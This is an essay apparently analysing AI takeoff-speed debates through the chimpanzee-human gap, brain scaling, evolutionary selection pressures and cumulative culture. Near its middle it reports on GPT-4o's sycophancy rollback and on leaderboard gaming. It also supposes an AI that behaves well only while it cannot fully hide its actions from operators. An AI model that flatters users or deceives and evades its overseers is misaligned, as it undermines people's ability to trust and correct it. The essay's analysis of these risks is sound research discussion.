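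Yudkowsky does not think Christiano's objection about selection defeats this inference, because the human case shows what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

The number of genetic changes is less certain than the argument suggests. The researchers who published the chimpanzee genome in 2005 counted about 35 million single-letter differences from the human one. Most probably have little or no effect, but nobody knows how many contributed to human abilities. Yudkowsky's own formula gives a rough limit on the number of changes that had to happen one after another. Six million years is about 240,000 generations, enough for about 270 successive changes that each take 875 generations. Many independent mutations could also have spread at the same time.

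Although a few hundred steps is very little for evolution, reproducing them could take engineers many separate discoveries. If each step brought a modest gain, developers following the same path would see a long series of modest improvements, possibly within a few years. The argument therefore supports a short path from narrow to general ability better than it supports a single leap. A leap would require one or two steps to have contributed most of the gain, which the genetic evidence does not show.

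Even if humans did cross such a threshold, there might be nothing comparable above them. Yudkowsky considers an idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), that any mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable. The idea is appealing because even a simple computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that an immortal person who could not understand linear algebra could still simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, but the person would still not understand it, because the understanding would be on the tape. He also doubts that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold, given that humans cannot rewrite their own brains or expand onto new hardware.

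### More brain or a new design

Humans may differ from chimpanzees mainly because they have more brain of the same kind or mainly because their brains have a new design, and Yudkowsky favours the second explanation. An organ's size can change quickly under strong selection, so he thinks the path to humans would have been much shorter if enlarging the *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce them.

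The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have produced much of the evidence for the other explanation. They dissolve brain tissue into a liquid and count the cell nuclei in samples of it to compare the number of neurons in different species. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, to neurons elsewhere is also normal for a primate, and some other primates have a higher one. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans.

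The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts 16 billion of these, or 19%, in the cortex, well within the range of 12% to 25% found in most mammals. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the total is much less certain than the usual figure suggests and could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion would be around twice the usual estimates for the largest great apes.

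The total number of neurons alone cannot explain intelligence, however. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. About 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has around 6 billion, far fewer than the human cortex alone. A defender of the scale explanation can say that only cortical neurons matter, but then intelligence also depends on how a brain distributes its neurons, which is part of its design.

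Other evidence suggests that human brains are not just enlarged ape brains. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the human neocortex, which accounts for most of the cortex, is the size expected for a primate. But it also cites figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann in which the prefrontal cortex, which is important in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Brodmann worked in the early twentieth century, and later researchers have disagreed about the region's boundaries and whether it is larger than expected.

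Geneticists have found changes of both kinds. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of one short stretch of protein-coding DNA drove the growth in neuron numbers in monkeys, apes and humans. If so, a simple genetic change added many neurons. Ian Fiddes and colleagues (2018) linked another set of duplicated genes, NOTCH2NL, to a longer period in which stem cells multiply before becoming neurons, which would also increase the number of neurons. Cécile Charrier and colleagues (2012) found something closer to a change in design. In mice, a human-specific copy of the gene SRGAP2 made the connections between neurons mature more slowly and become denser.

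These explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If a bigger brain was enough, developers should keep getting large gains by training bigger versions of existing systems. The gains would be expensive, and outsiders could anticipate them by watching data centres being built. If a new design was necessary, bigger versions of the wrong system might gain little until a researcher with modest resources found the missing idea, and outsiders would have much less warning.

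Larger brains and better algorithms can also reinforce each other. Yudkowsky compares this to a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%, which is a bad purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a better algorithm helps more in a larger brain, and it also makes further increases in brain size more useful. Hominins may have benefited from this loop for millions of years, in which case there is no single answer to how much of the difference came from size.

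### What a brain three or four times larger means for AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computing power used to train leading AI models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate it triples in 8 months and quadruples in 10. If the human advantage came simply from a brain three or four times as large, AI developers would be making the same proportional increase in less than a year.

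However, brain size is more like the size of a model than the compute used to train it. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Developers often increase training data in proportion to model size, and compute then grows with the square of the size. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Increase in size | Time if compute grows in step with size | Time if the data grows too |
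|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 21 months |

Either way, AI compute has grown by such a multiple many times. Fivefold growth each year for five years multiplies compute by 3,125, or almost six successive quadruplings. No single one of these steps has produced a gap between successive AI systems as wide as the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky mentions the step from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3, when many abilities seemed to appear together. But GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so that step was a far larger increase in size than the one from chimpanzee to human.

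This is strong evidence against the simplest scaling version, in which tripling any capable mind produces a gap of that kind. It is weaker evidence against a threshold version, in which an increase makes an enormous difference only at one point. Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that adding hardware alone might push an AI past such a point, as adding identical uranium bricks can start a chain reaction, but he saw no way to estimate the probability. A threshold with no stated location is compatible with almost any amount of smooth progress, so the threshold version gains little support from not being ruled out.

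The record of AI also counts against Yudkowsky's low opinion of scale. He wrote that the story of AI had always been mostly about software and that predicting AI from the growth of computing power seemed "entirely pointless". Since then, training larger versions of broadly similar designs has greatly improved language models. No single tripling stands out, but the gains from many successive increases have added up to a very large change.

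AI Impacts also objects to the idea that adding hardware would produce a sudden jump. If more hardware were a cheap way to get much better results, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it as they approached AGI. A company that already trains on half of the computing power it can obtain, for example, can only double its use quickly, however large the returns are. A jump would require hardware increases to become profitable suddenly. AI Impacts knows of no particular reason to expect this unless another abrupt change came first, such as the discovery of a much better algorithm.

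### Byrnes's undiscovered core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects such a discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet and that language models lack. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.)

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and computers without any further change to the brain's design. Byrnes thinks an AI with the same core could learn a new job as a person does, so nobody would need to collect special training data or adapt the system first.

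Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need very little computing power, and guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first version that looked clearly relevant to AGI from superintelligence. He says that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about language models and their successors, puts the corresponding work at millions of person-years. He expects the change to take two years at most, and thinks it could happen within a single training run.

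Byrnes's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, does not depend on an AI improving itself. He thinks that by the time an AI was good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, the same general ability would already have made it extremely capable at everything else. The jump would come from the AI's design, and self-improvement would only shorten the last part of the jump.

Byrnes explains the lack of warning by comparing two ways of learning. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate what people have written, but he thinks imitation limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch. AlphaZero needed much work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go far beyond it. Such a system would attract little attention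 until it could do something language models could not, and by then most of the work would be finished.

His critics doubt that the core would arrive all at once. One reader, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that researchers would first have an incomplete and inefficient version, which they could combine with language models to get useful results early. If that version needed 1,000 times as much computing as the final one, a large company could still run it in a data centre, and the public would see it well before anybody could run the final version at home.

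Evolution supports this reply, because natural selection usually keeps a new part of the brain only if it helps straight away. The brain's design should therefore contain many parts that were useful before the rest existed. Byrnes can respond that engineers may copy the parts in a different order. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place, even though its inventors built many cruder engines that worked. Copying in a different order makes a sudden arrival possible, but that doesn't explain why engineers would happen to leave the essential piece until last.

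The size of the genome does not show how simple the core is either. A human genome contains under a gigabyte of information, which limits how much design a child can inherit, but it could still hold thousands of separate inventions. Even a design with only twenty difficult parts might take decades to work out. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* adds that some of the design may depend on processes in the developing body other than the genes.

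Others doubt that the cortex works on some important principle that AI lacks. One commenter points out that several designs now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models, and thinks this suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replies that all of these designs might share a limitation that a different approach would avoid. A commenter who has modelled the brain thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models mainly lack something like the brain regions beneath the cortex. On that view, developers could reach AGI by adding parts to existing systems, and their progress would be easier to follow.

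The Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats novelty as a matter of degree. It arranges past advances like an evolutionary tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through the transformer in 2017 to models that reason step by step in 2024. A future AGI might branch off from today's systems at a recent point or a very early one. Byrnes's prediction of a jump depends on the branch being early, because a recent one would let developers reuse most of what they already have.

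Even if Byrnes is right that the missing idea is simple, that would not by itself make a jump likely. AI Impacts observes that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities in technology are rare. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely leap suddenly when they could have done so years earlier, though he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also compares the missing idea to a mathematical proof that looks elegant once found but takes generations to find.

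Unlike the evidence from brain growth and gene counts, Byrnes's argument offers a specific explanation of why a powerful AI might look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous. But his figures for computing power and research time are guesses, as he says himself, and the comparison with chimpanzees does little to check them. The short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees to humans suggests that human intelligence evolved easily once a chimpanzee-like brain existed. Engineers have no such brain to start from, and Byrnes expects them to take perhaps 5 to 25 years to build AGI.

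## The objection that evolution was not selecting for technology

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both treat the human case as evidence of how intelligence behaves as it improves. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argues that it is poor evidence, because natural selection was not trying to produce the abilities that set humans apart. Richard Ngo, who examined the essay in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), named this the changing selection pressures argument. It has four steps:

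1. When a process keeps selecting for something, that thing tends to improve smoothly, while other things can change abruptly.
2. Evolution was not selecting the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build up knowledge.
3. AI developers do select for usefulness, which includes being good at science and technology.
4. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise more smoothly than the technological ability of apes did.

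A chimpanzee's success depends on skills such as finding food and keeping allies, which overlap only slightly with designing tools. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once technological skill became an advantage, selection could have improved it quickly. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* (2021) explains that on this view, a graph of intelligence would look continuous if it started when selection for intelligence began.

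One reply is that evolution always selects for reproductive success, which technology has greatly increased in humans. Christiano gives two answers. Evolution cannot look ahead, so it does not favour a skill for the help it will give distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, while much of the benefit of knowledge goes to groups. A hominin who invents a better trap, for example, has an advantage only until her neighbours copy it.

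AI Impacts similarly argues that evolution was selecting for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and that humans may not be disproportionately better than earlier hominins by that measure. If so, selection for human-like success could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. *Homo floresiensis* is a partial example, since its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's and archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains. But it may have descended from hominins with larger brains, and its tools were simple.

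### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and his colleagues published no full response for some time. In a 2019 LessWrong thread, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, one of them said that they still disagreed but had been busy with other work. Yudkowsky gave a detailed reply in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, going through *Takeoff Speeds* section by section.

Yudkowsky agrees that evolution was not selecting for general ability, and that the path may look somewhat different when developers are selecting for it. But he thinks Christiano has shown only that the two paths differ, and that Christiano has to assume paths are smooth by default to conclude that the new one will be. Yudkowsky calls this an "argument from ignorance".

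He also stands by his inference from the small number of genetic changes. He thinks no ape had a tenth of humanity's impact because of how the underlying mental machinery works. He adds examples from technology, where, for example, no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano replies that large leaps are easier where people have spent little money. He thinks Go programs improved abruptly when a large laboratory entered a field that individual programmers had led, and that even this jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expects that by the time AI could transform the world, companies will have invested so much that they will already have made the easy improvements.

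Yudkowsky grants that the first AI with truly general abilities might be weaker than a human. He doubts that this would give people years of warning, because someone could soon run the same design with 100 times as much computing power. The two therefore disagree mainly about how long people will have between the first weak general system and a dangerous one.

### What each side has to prove

Christiano uses this argument to challenge the human case as evidence for a jump and to predict that AI will improve smoothly. The challenge is much easier to support than the prediction, because it requires only a plausible alternative explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

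He argues that the more plausible his explanation was to begin with, the less the human case can change anyone's mind about the nature of intelligence. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the theory that intelligence jumps even when a process selects for it, and thinks this theory would make the human gap certain. On the rival theory, intelligence improves smoothly under selection, so the gap appears only if evolution was not selecting for intelligence.

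If that explanation has a 50% chance of being true under the rival theory, the human gap is twice as likely under the jump theory, and the jump theory's probability rises from 10% to about 18%. If that chance is only 5%, the gap is 20 times as likely under the jump theory, and the theory's probability rises from 10% to about 69%.

Yudkowsky answers that theories that explain away inconvenient facts often deserve a low starting probability. But Christiano could see that evolution was not selecting for science without relying on the human gap, and Yudkowsky agrees that it was not. Christiano's explanation is weaker where it assumes that selecting for technology would have produced a gradual rise.

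The objection makes the human case weaker evidence, but it is not enough to show that AI will improve smoothly. Christiano needs other evidence for that, such as the rarity of large discontinuities in technology. Ngo mentions another reason in Christiano's favour: people can fill the gaps in what an AI can do. A program that does four-fifths of an accountant's work can save the accountant time, whereas an animal that lacks one vital ability may die. Useful intermediate stages should therefore be easier to find in engineering than in nature.

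Even if a compact design for general intelligence exists, Yudkowsky also has to show that developers are likely to find it before weaker designs have had large effects. The existence of humans does not show this. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again later in 2021, Yudkowsky said we know that ability takes off at some sufficiently high level, as it did in humans. Christiano answered that AI would improve gradually even at tasks such as advancing AI research without human help, and that people could measure the improvement.

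### Ngo's two questions

Ngo breaks the dispute into two questions, which he admits are hard to define precisely. The first is whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and he puts the chance that they would at about 50%. The second is whether humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs, and he puts the chance that they will at 30%.

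In the comments on the post, Christiano explains that by "simple" he means changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. That period is less than 2% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. One reader points out that Christiano's argument seems to need a yes to both questions. If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15%, so the objection has an 85% chance of failing.

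Ngo nevertheless says he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He thinks the discussion had become too narrow to cover most of the relevant considerations, and he says the two questions are closely linked. Even if Christiano's objection failed completely, the original comparison between apes and machines could still be wrong for other reasons.

Ngo answers the question about animals by separating general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but very poor at the cultural ones. He gives rough probabilities for which explanation matters most.

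| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | A jump could occur even if developers select for usefulness |
| Evolution did not select for it directly | 45% | Direct selection could avoid the jump |
| It is too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Progress could be rapid once the other skills exist |

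Culture might become useful only late because animals must copy one another accurately before knowledge can build up, or because it is more useful in large groups. Alternatively, selection for cultural skills may have been missing because a speaker gains nothing from language without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo doubts that this obstacle was decisive, since chimpanzees help one another in other ways despite similar problems, and language could have begun among relatives. He still gives missing selection the most weight as an explanation, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

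A toy model shows why it matters which of the 40% and 45% explanations is correct. Suppose technological ability is general skill multiplied by cultural skill, each skill ranges from 1 to 10, and one skill rises by one point in each step. Evolution raises general skill to 10 before it raises cultural skill, because culture brings individuals no advantage. A developer always raises whichever skill adds more to technological ability. In the threshold version of the model, cultural skill has no effect until general skill reaches 9.

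| Steps taken | Evolution | Developer | Developer with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 36 | 27 |
| 14 | 60 | 64 | 63 |
| 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without a threshold, the developer's progress speeds up gradually, as Christiano expects, but with one, direct selection produces almost the same sudden change as evolution did. Planning ahead could make the jump larger, because a developer who had already raised cultural skill to 10 would see technological ability go from 8 to 90 when general skill rose from 8 to 9. The objection therefore works only if the missing skill would have been useful at lower levels too.

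Ngo's doubts about developers come mostly from the history of science. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspects that, without having seen an example of cultural learning, nobody would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. AI researchers at least have humans as an example, though they still understand little about how human intelligence works.

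The growth of computing power could make such oversights matter more. If new ideas mainly substitute for computing power, steady growth in hardware will smooth out the effects of irregular discoveries. If an idea becomes more valuable with more computing power, finding it late will produce a larger jump. Ngo thinks AI used to be closer to the first case but may have moved towards the second, as researchers rely less on building expert knowledge into their programs.

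### Shah's distinction between aim and skill

In the discussion, Ngo asks whether developers, like evolution, might overlook simple improvements. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objects that this is the wrong question, because Christiano's argument does not depend on developers being clever. Even if they were as bad at improving things as evolution is, Shah would expect usefulness to rise continuously as long as they always judged their systems by usefulness.

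He compares evolution to a physicist who needs some abstract algebra for a new project. After years of physics, the physicist learns it quickly, so anyone measuring only knowledge of algebra would see a sudden leap. It would be odd to call it a mistake not to have learned algebra sooner, because the physicist's aim was to learn physics. Likewise, he says, evolution was selecting for reproduction, so it did not overlook culture.

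Ngo replies that, because culture eventually helped humans reproduce, the same facts can be described by saying either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was bad at increasing reproduction in the long run. Shah accepts that the second description is not false, but he thinks it is a poor guide to AI because humans are far better than evolution at planning for the long term.

He then asks whether a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would have more offspring. If it would, selection would have favoured culture from early on, so the delay suggests that the early steps were difficult. If it would not, the delay is very weak evidence about how hard those steps are for someone who wants to take them.

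Shah is right that Christiano's argument depends mostly on the aim. But skill also affects whether AI will improve smoothly, because people can want a useful system and still spend years on the wrong design. Shah adds that greater skill can cause jumps as well as prevent them, since discoveries such as nuclear fission require deep understanding.

### Breeding monkeys for a technological civilisation

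Ngo proposes a thought experiment that separates the two explanations more clearly. People breed monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys achieve one. Ngo says Christiano would expect the monkeys to progress much more continuously than human ancestors did, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a pattern similar to that of human ancestors.

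Shah agrees with Christiano, provided the breeder can reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Otherwise the breeder would have nothing to select at first, because no monkey can smelt metal. The breeder could start with monkeys that copy a new way of opening a box, then favour those that help their young learn it. The breeder could also select whole groups, so that a good teacher counted as a success even if it had few offspring. On Christiano's view, this should produce small-brained monkeys with a crude but useful culture, an intermediate stage that natural selection did little to favour.

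Yudkowsky did not discuss this experiment, but his argument suggests a different result. The monkeys might get better at opening boxes for many generations without becoming much better at anything else. Then one line would acquire the missing mental ability and begin to succeed at tasks it had not been bred for. Rewarding small signs of progress would not prevent this if those signs came from narrow tricks.

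*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* (2018) gives a reason to think direct selection makes jumps more likely: a process that always moves in the direction of fastest improvement should reach any steep rise sooner than one that wanders. Evolution takes small steps, so if it still produced a sudden rise in ability, a steep rise probably exists. A reader replies that evolution may have started selecting for intelligence only recently and then made fast but continuous progress, in which case the record doesn't show how steep the underlying rise was.

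Breeding experiments provide only limited evidence on this objection. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and after two generations the two groups differed in brain size by about 9%. The large-brained females did better on a numerical learning test, but large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Selection can therefore change brains quickly when a breeder tolerates drawbacks that natural selection might eliminate.

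Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) studied foxes that Russian researchers had bred only for tameness, and found that the young foxes could follow human gestures as well as puppies could. This fits both Christiano's claim that abilities can change quickly when nobody selects for them and Yudkowsky's claim that narrow selection can bring unexpected abilities. Neither experiment came close to producing cumulative culture, so neither shows whether the monkeys would face a threshold.

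### Whether developers select for the right abilities

Christiano's comparison of AI with technology in general depends on developers selecting for usefulness and getting it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he prefers animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy for AI training, much as Boudry and Friederich do. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, takes the same view. (Gradient descent is the method that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its score.)

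But breeders select for what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that Christiano's case assumes developers select for intelligence itself, when in practice they use many narrow substitutes for it. Ngo makes a similar point about usefulness. Developers might train a system on whatever difficult tasks are easiest to score and hope that its skills carry over to other work, as GPT-3's did.

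This concern applies to recent systems too. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Companies compare the resulting models on benchmarks and keep versions that customers will pay for. At each stage, a model can improve more on the measure than in usefulness.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, days after releasing it because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking based on users'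 votes. Choosing the best of many versions raises the score partly through luck.

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured usefulness more directly. In its trial, 16 experienced developers carried out 246 programming tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, although they had expected to be 24% faster. The sample was small and the tools have since improved greatly, but the result shows that programs can do well on coding benchmarks before they save experts time.

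These cases weaken the claim that developers select directly for usefulness, but they also show people correcting their mistakes. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, whereas nobody was overseeing natural selection who could notice that chimpanzees were missing out on culture. Companies also try to make their measures more realistic. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares AI output with work by experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Over several years, customers' spending should favour systems that help them, even if each training run uses a flawed score.

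Christiano also predicted that AI projects would not suddenly go from ignoring a valuable skill to selecting for it. He said this could happen within a single training run but did not expect it across the field. The recent shift to training models on long chains of reasoning partly tests this prediction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that its developers rewarded mainly for correct final answers. During training, its average score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to recheck its own work without being shown examples.

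This looks like a new selection pressure greatly improving an ability that already existed in a weak form. However, developers had been trying to improve mathematical skill for years, so the main change was in their method, not their aim. Christiano's argument is compatible with a better method, provided the gain over the best earlier systems is not too large.

Christiano's argument offers less reassurance about AI takeover. Customers pay for software and advice, and few want a system that can deceive its operators or evade their control. The first step of his argument implies that abilities nobody selects for can change rapidly while usefulness rises smoothly. Yudkowsky describes how a small change in such an ability could have a large effect. A system that could hide 95% of what it was doing might behave well to avoid detection, while a slightly more capable one that was sure it could hide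 everything might stop behaving well. Developers would learn little about that difference from sales figures and benchmarks for useful work, so they would have to test for deception separately.

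## Whether the jump came from individual minds or shared culture

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about why the gap between apes and humans opened, but much of that gap may lie outside individual minds. Humans could have become much better at thinking, or only somewhat better at learning from one another, which would have let knowledge accumulate for thousands of years after their brains stopped growing.

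Cumulative culture is knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations, until they exceed what one individual could invent. Many animals have simpler traditions. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, cite a count of 39 behaviours that are customary in some chimpanzee populations and missing in others. But a single chimpanzee might have been able to invent even the most complex of these, whereas no person could invent a satellite alone.

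According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans differ from other apes mainly in their skills for learning from others, communicating with them and working out what they are thinking. These skills appear early in childhood and let children absorb what their group already knows, which makes them better at almost everything as adults. If this is right, a small change in minds had an enormous effect, but most of it came many generations later, when there was more to learn. Whether machines could make a similar jump would then depend on whether they too have a store of knowledge that they cannot yet pass on.

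### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the hypothesis on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. All three groups attempted the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and comparing quantities, and the social tasks included following a person's gaze and copying the solution to a puzzle. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by similar margins on both kinds of task.

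| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' attention and aims | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. The overall social score is the average of the last three rows, so learning from a demonstration makes up a third of it, even though it had only three trials per participant. Those three trials account for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without them, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

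Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, but they differed on some of them. Chimpanzees were far better at using the stick, while children were better at inferring where a reward was from a noise or a change of shape. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected that the comparison was unfair. The children were tested by their own species with a parent in the room, while the apes had to read the signals of a different species. The original paper already contained a partial answer. It cites earlier studies in which it made no significant difference whether the partner was a human or an ape, and reports that the apes were bolder than the children in the test setting. But the chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries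 and the children in family homes, so the groups differed in much more than species.

A tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is also weak evidence that their physical intelligence is equal if the tests can barely distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did largely as well as the apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

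Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) compared children and young apes between the ages of two and four. At two, the two groups did about equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead. The hypothesis predicts this, because the children had spent two more years learning from adults. But a general intelligence that takes longer to develop would produce the same result.

Another version of the hypothesis links individual intelligence and culture. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, argue that selection for learning from others also improves an animal's ability to learn alone. They compared two species of orangutan in zoos and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. If selection for social learning had the same effect in hominins,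 nobody can neatly divide the human advantage between brains and culture.

### Lone explorers and small populations

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard University, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not clever enough on their own to survive in most of the places where humans live. Some of his evidence comes from explorers who starved where other people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but Henrich thinks they left out preparation steps that made it safe. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition lost 129 men after ice trapped its ships in 1846 near King William Island, where Inuit families had long lived.

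These stories have no control group. Burke had driven away people who offered him help, and the island may not have had enough food for more than a hundred sailors, whatever they knew. A chimpanzee left alone in an unfamiliar forest might starve too. The cases show that people depend heavily on inherited knowledge, but not that a person without it is no more intelligent than an ape.

Henrich's work on population size adds a mechanism. In his 2004 model, learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but in a large group somebody is likely to do better than the person they copied, through luck or insight. The average level of skill then changes each generation by

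−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary, and N is how many there are. Skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is nine times β, the group needs about 4,550 learners to avoid losing skills. If better teaching reduces α to eight times β, it needs about 1,670. So a larger population can increase what a society can do, even if no one becomes more intelligent.

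Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its population of perhaps 4,000 stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and had a much smaller toolkit than mainland Australians when Europeans arrived. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to stop, since seals, for example, supplied more fat than fish. The bone tools also disappeared thousands of years after the island was cut off.

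Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) looked for the effect in ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations generally had more kinds of fishing tool. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the sample was small, and the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had fewer kinds than Tikopia, with 1,500. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argue that the archaeological evidence does not fit the theory. They also object to its account of learning, because children in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best expert available.

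Laboratory experiments support Henrich more clearly. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, describes studies in which people pass on and modify objects such as paper airplanes and baskets. Improvements build up more readily in larger or partly connected groups, and with teaching or language. People can improve a design over time without understanding why it works if they copy the successful versions. The experiments last hours rather than centuries, so they show that group size can matter, but not how much it mattered in Tasmania or in human evolution.

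### How better copying can produce a sudden gain

Suppose each person who tries to learn a technique succeeds with probability p, and the technique disappears at the first failure. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people who hold it in turn is 1/(1−p). With a 90% success rate the chain is 10 people long, with 95% it is 20, and with 99% it is 100. (Ngo uses the first of these steps to suggest that culture may become useful quite suddenly as other skills improve.)

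Lewis and Laland studied the longer-term effect with a computer model. They used the rate at which a group loses cultural traits as a stand-in for copying accuracy, because accurate copying makes traits last longer. They did not simulate each act of copying. Each group began with two simple traits out of a possible ten and went through 5,000 events. In each event it invented one of the remaining simple traits, combined two traits, modified one or lost one.

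Cumulative culture developed only when losses made up no more than half of the events, and its richness rose sharply when that share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in the overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for the rate of combination. Inventing traits from scratch made no significant difference.

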